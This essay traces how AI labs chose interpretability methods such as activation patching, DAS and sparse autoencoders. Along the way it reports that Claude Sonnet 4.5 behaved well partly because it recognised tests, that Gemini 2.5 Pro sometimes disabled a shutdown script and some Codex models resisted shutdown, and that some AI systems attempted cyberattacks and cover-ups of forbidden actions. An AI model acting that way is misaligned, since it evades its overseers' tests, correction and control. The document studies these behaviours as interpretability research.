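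The DeepMind team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on tests of misalignment, largely because it could tell that they were tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction computed from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple method. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might contain something related to misalignment, though they doubt it. They also report that several other directions stopped Claude from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. It is therefore unclear which effect of the successful direction caused the increase, and a more careful causal test could help settle that.

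In the team's own example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Methods that use a model's internals took a lot of resources to apply to Gemini, so the researchers began by reading its reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and they did not investigate further. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with that instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

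The team's advice on activation patching is mixed. They see little difference between designing a careful patching experiment and choosing a precise edit to a prompt, since both require thinking about what else the change might affect. On this view, patching is good training even for people who end up doing something else. But they also complain that models compensate for interventions, which makes the results harder to interpret. And they no longer count GPT-2 Small, the source of most classic patching results, among the settings where they expect a project to be useful by default.

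Reasoning models create a further difficulty. They write thousands of tokens and pick each one at random from their predictions. A gradient cannot pass through a random pick, so attribution patching can estimate the effect on the next token but not on an answer that comes much later. Exact patching still works, but the researcher has to compare rates over many responses. Suppose that 30 responses are enough to measure a rate, and that the model has 5,120 attention heads, as Chinchilla does:

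patching every head: 5,120 × 30 = 153,600 responses

patching 45 components chosen in advance: 45 × 30 = 1,350 responses

trying ten edits to the prompt: 10 × 30 = 300 responses

The middle figure shows that patching is still feasible for someone who knows which parts of the model to patch. Lieberum and colleagues knew this after calculating direct effects, but an investigator with one puzzling transcript usually doesn't.

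The DeepMind team found that each added layer of complexity brings more code, more settings and more places for bugs, on top of the computing time. They warn, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." But they write that anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool.

The researchers deny that they were trying to prove themselves useful to Google, but one would expect them to say that either way. Their views and work had changed before the announcement, which is better evidence for their account. The podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025 and reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Kramár's posts on the forum LessWrong start with AtP\*, the improved version of attribution patching, followed by several on building better sparse autoencoders and then one on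 the autoencoders' disappointing results. The team also criticizes its own record, saying it learned little from its first six months of work on autoencoders. Their examples reveal less about their motives, because they say in a footnote that the Sonnet case illustrates lessons from many projects and was not the real reason for their beliefs.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science.

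DeepMind's researchers were pleasantly surprised by how much they could learn from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey, by contrast, worries that written reasoning is becoming less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. If that continues, reading a model's reasoning, the easiest method on DeepMind's list, will become less useful, and researchers will need to look inside models more often.

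They may not need to patch them more often. Lindsey's team is also under pressure from incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to find out what the model was "thinking" or which part of its situation drove the decision. Researchers can approach the first question by translating activations into text, and the second by editing the prompt. Patching has a clearer advantage when the suspected cause is something the model worked out halfway through a task, because no edit to the prompt will remove only that.

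Lindsey's account fits what the team had already published. The reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which relied on reading activations and on steering, came out months before the update. Anthropic's page about the team now emphasises real models and plain-language descriptions of how they work internally. But the July 2026 study of unspoken concepts in Claude used ordinary patching to check its new lens, so the method is still in use despite the change of priorities.

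### Objections to the pragmatic turn

Mueller and colleagues argued in 2024 that interpretability lacked shared theoretical foundations and that researchers judged their methods by improvised standards. They proposed causal mediation as common ground. Geiger, Bau, Nanda and Lindsey all co-wrote the 2025 list of open problems with Sharkey and colleagues. The people who later explained the labs' change of direction therefore knew the case for rigour first-hand, so ignorance of it cannot explain what they did.

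*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes the sharpest version of that case. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis, which tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the photographs' emotional content. The same arithmetic applies to a patching sweep. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads even if none had any effect.

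Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the data could single out one explanation even in principle, a problem Sutter and colleagues raised for causal abstraction.

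This is a good argument for better experiments, but it gives a lab no particular reason to prefer patching to steering. Some of it is also compatible with the pragmatic approach. When Anthropic compared its steering directions with ones built from unrelated sentences, it ran roughly the kind of check that the salmon experiment shows is needed. The disagreement is mostly about whether success on a practical task is enough. A task can show that an intervention works but leave several possible explanations of why, and a wrong explanation may not hold for the next model.

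Another objection is that requiring every project to have a practical payoff will drive out important discoveries. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and some members want more of it. But the team thinks researchers already do plenty of it because they enjoy it.

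*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay from 2026, describes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a safety measure. It predicts that the second will gradually replace the first, because under the pragmatic approach, work on a model's internals has to compete with methods that take less effort. DeepMind's team can answer part of this concern, since its proxy tasks can be about understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. But the concern is realistic for patching. Someone who used patching to work out how Gemini handled the two conflicting instructions would have learned more than the team did, but would still have finished after the people who edited the prompt.

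Some researchers dispute the assumption that networks are too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the start-up Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early examples of neurons with several unrelated functions. After ordinary improvements to an image model's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, testing their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

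If these findings hold for frontier models, they would remove one reason for giving up on circuits. Researchers learn much more from patching a neuron when they already know what it contributes. Cammarata also expects AI agents to run many such experiments, which would reduce the human effort. But the essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and a model with clean neurons could still compensate when someone damages it.

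The pragmatic approach also involves fewer people than the attention it gets might suggest. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff, while Wiblin says hundreds of people work in mechanistic interpretability. Many of them can keep studying circuits regardless of what two labs decide.

### Seven researchers and their employers

Methods can also spread when researchers move between institutions. The table shows where seven researchers who recur in this history have worked, based on the affiliations on their papers and posts.

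| Researcher | Method and setting | Later affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Attribution patching, begun at Anthropic and published independently | Google DeepMind |
| Arthur Conmy | Indirect-object circuit at Redwood; edge attribution patching as an independent | Google DeepMind |
| Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill | Path patching at Redwood | Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Causal scrubbing at Redwood | FAR AI, a nonprofit |
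| Samuel Marks | Circuits of SAE features, with Bau and Belinkov | Anthropic |
| Dan Mossing | Attribution for SAE features at OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Atticus Geiger | Distributed alignment search (DAS), largely at Stanford | Pr(AI)²R, a research group |

Nanda's move is the best evidence that researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, since Google DeepMind published AtP\* after Nanda joined. Conmy similarly moved from Redwood to the same DeepMind team. The two researchers in the table who took Redwood's stricter methods elsewhere went to organisations that don't train frontier models, and so did Geiger.

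However, these seven are not a representative sample, and we can't tell from an affiliation why somebody moved. Labs presumably hire people whose methods already interest them, in which case the move results from that interest rather than causing it. Mossing, for example, co-wrote OpenAI's attribution study in December 2025 and by May 2026 was a co-author of Anthropic's paper on translating activations into text, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. That paper's one use of attribution was a graph of a kind Anthropic was already producing before Mossing arrived. Given about twenty authors and only five months between the two papers, this case neither supports nor refutes the idea that Mossing brought a method along.

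Kramár, by comparison, changed methods without changing employer. After AtP\*, Kramár worked on sparse autoencoders and then signed the statement that played them down. Evidently a team can set a method aside to pursue its current question, even when the person who improved that method is still on the team.

Researchers also influence people who work on other methods. In their acknowledgements, the DeepMind team thanks people who had argued for pragmatism before them, including Buck Shlegeris and Lawrence Chan, who worked on causal scrubbing, and Christopher Potts, who helped invent DAS. So the team was in touch with the inventors of both methods and took general advice from them about how to do research.

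### Courses and mentors

Most people learn activation patching long before a lab hires them. ARENA's public exercises have students patch GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task and then use path patching to trace its circuit. Edge attribution patching came out of a hackathon at ARENA, which suggests that the course was producing people who could improve the methods as well as repeat them.

MATS, where Makelov and Lange worked with Nanda on misleading subspaces, links researchers more directly to the labs because it pairs newcomers with established mentors. Google DeepMind's team has supervised many projects since. In one, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning an unwanted cue that appeared in all of its training data. After several failed attempts, they removed the concept's directions from the model's activations during training. In another, Oscar Obeso and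 Javier Ferrando found SAE features that seemed to track whether a model recognised a person or place. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent facts or decline to answer.

Both projects use interventions to control a model rather than to locate a circuit. Students still learn to change an activation and measure the result, but their mentors now point them towards other uses of that skill. Anthropic's side of the programme looks similar. Christina Lu led a MATS project under Lindsey about what makes up a model's "Assistant" persona. The team explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction they could adjust to try to make the model harder to manipulate. Lu later appeared as an Anthropic author on the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

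Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. As a fellow, Shone worked with Dunlap on a study of neurons that continued the use of component-level interventions there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report another fellowship project, which made the lens from the study of unspoken concepts more reliable at reading a model's intermediate steps. They grouped the activations at each layer into clusters, calculated a separate set of average gradients for each cluster, and learned how much weight to give each set, mostly to discard noisy ones. A newcomer trained on this project would learn a lot about gradients but nothing in particular about swapping activations.

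Neither DAS nor causal scrubbing had a comparable route into the labs. Redwood started one for its own methods with the REMIX programme, but it gave up interpretability within months, so nobody remained there to mentor the next group. Anyone can run DAS with the pyvene library, but users still have to find a project and a way into a lab themselves. The best-known MATS paper on DAS, by Makelov and Lange, is a warning about how the method can mislead, so a student who learned DAS through that programme would have learned about its failures early.

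### Four explanations compared

Four things could explain which methods the labs took up: how much compute a method needs on a large model, how well it suits the labs' questions, how far researchers trust its results, and who knows whom. The predictions from these explanations are often the same. The table shows how much uptake each one predicts in four cases, including sparse autoencoders for comparison. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

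| Explanation | Sparse autoencoders | Attribution patching | DAS | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at scale | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Fit with the labs' questions | High | High | Low | Low |
| Measured validity | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Social ties | High | High | Low | High |
| What happened | High | High, in altered form | None in the labs' papers | A little, in altered form |

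Labs don't patch every component of a reasoning model because it would take too much computation, and DeepMind's researchers gave the same reason for starting with simpler methods on Gemini. But computation doesn't explain why labs have favored autoencoders over DAS. Anthropic trained a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while DAS can need as little as one learned direction per variable. Labs will evidently spend a lot of computation on a tool they expect to use on many questions.

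Validity is the weakest explanation, at least as outsiders have measured it. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, DAS outperformed SAE features at locating known variables. But researchers' beliefs at the time may have mattered more than later measurements. Lieberum and colleagues preferred another method to DAS in 2023 partly because they feared accidental fits, and Nanda co-wrote the paper showing that such fits occur. So doubts about validity probably did count against DAS at Google DeepMind. They cannot be the general explanation, because all three labs use steering, which can also push a model into states it would never reach by itself.

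Causal scrubbing is the hardest case to explain by social ties. Redwood had close links with the people who went to Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's researchers drew heavily on the method, yet no lab adopted it in full. Ties seem to explain which tools people thought of first. Courses and mentors taught patching, so a new hire could be expected to know it, whereas each user had to be persuaded separately to use DAS.

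The idea that labs use methods that fit their questions matches all four cases, but the match is slightly suspect because it is easy to decide afterwards that an unused method didn't suit the question. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives a version that is easier to test: autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening in a model, but do worse than steering and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want. DAS is used in the second situation, where the alternative at a lab is a direction that someone can compute from two prompts in an afternoon. DAS would have to outperform that direction by enough to justify proposing an algorithm and training a rotation.

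The explanations also lead to different predictions about the next few years. If the work involved was the main obstacle, patching should become more common in release reports as AI agents take over coding and running experiments. If the labs' questions matter more, easier experiments won't be enough, and patching will spread mainly in cases where investigators can construct a matched transcript in which the model behaved well. If social ties matter more, the change should be sudden, with DAS appearing in a lab's papers soon after the lab hires someone who uses it.
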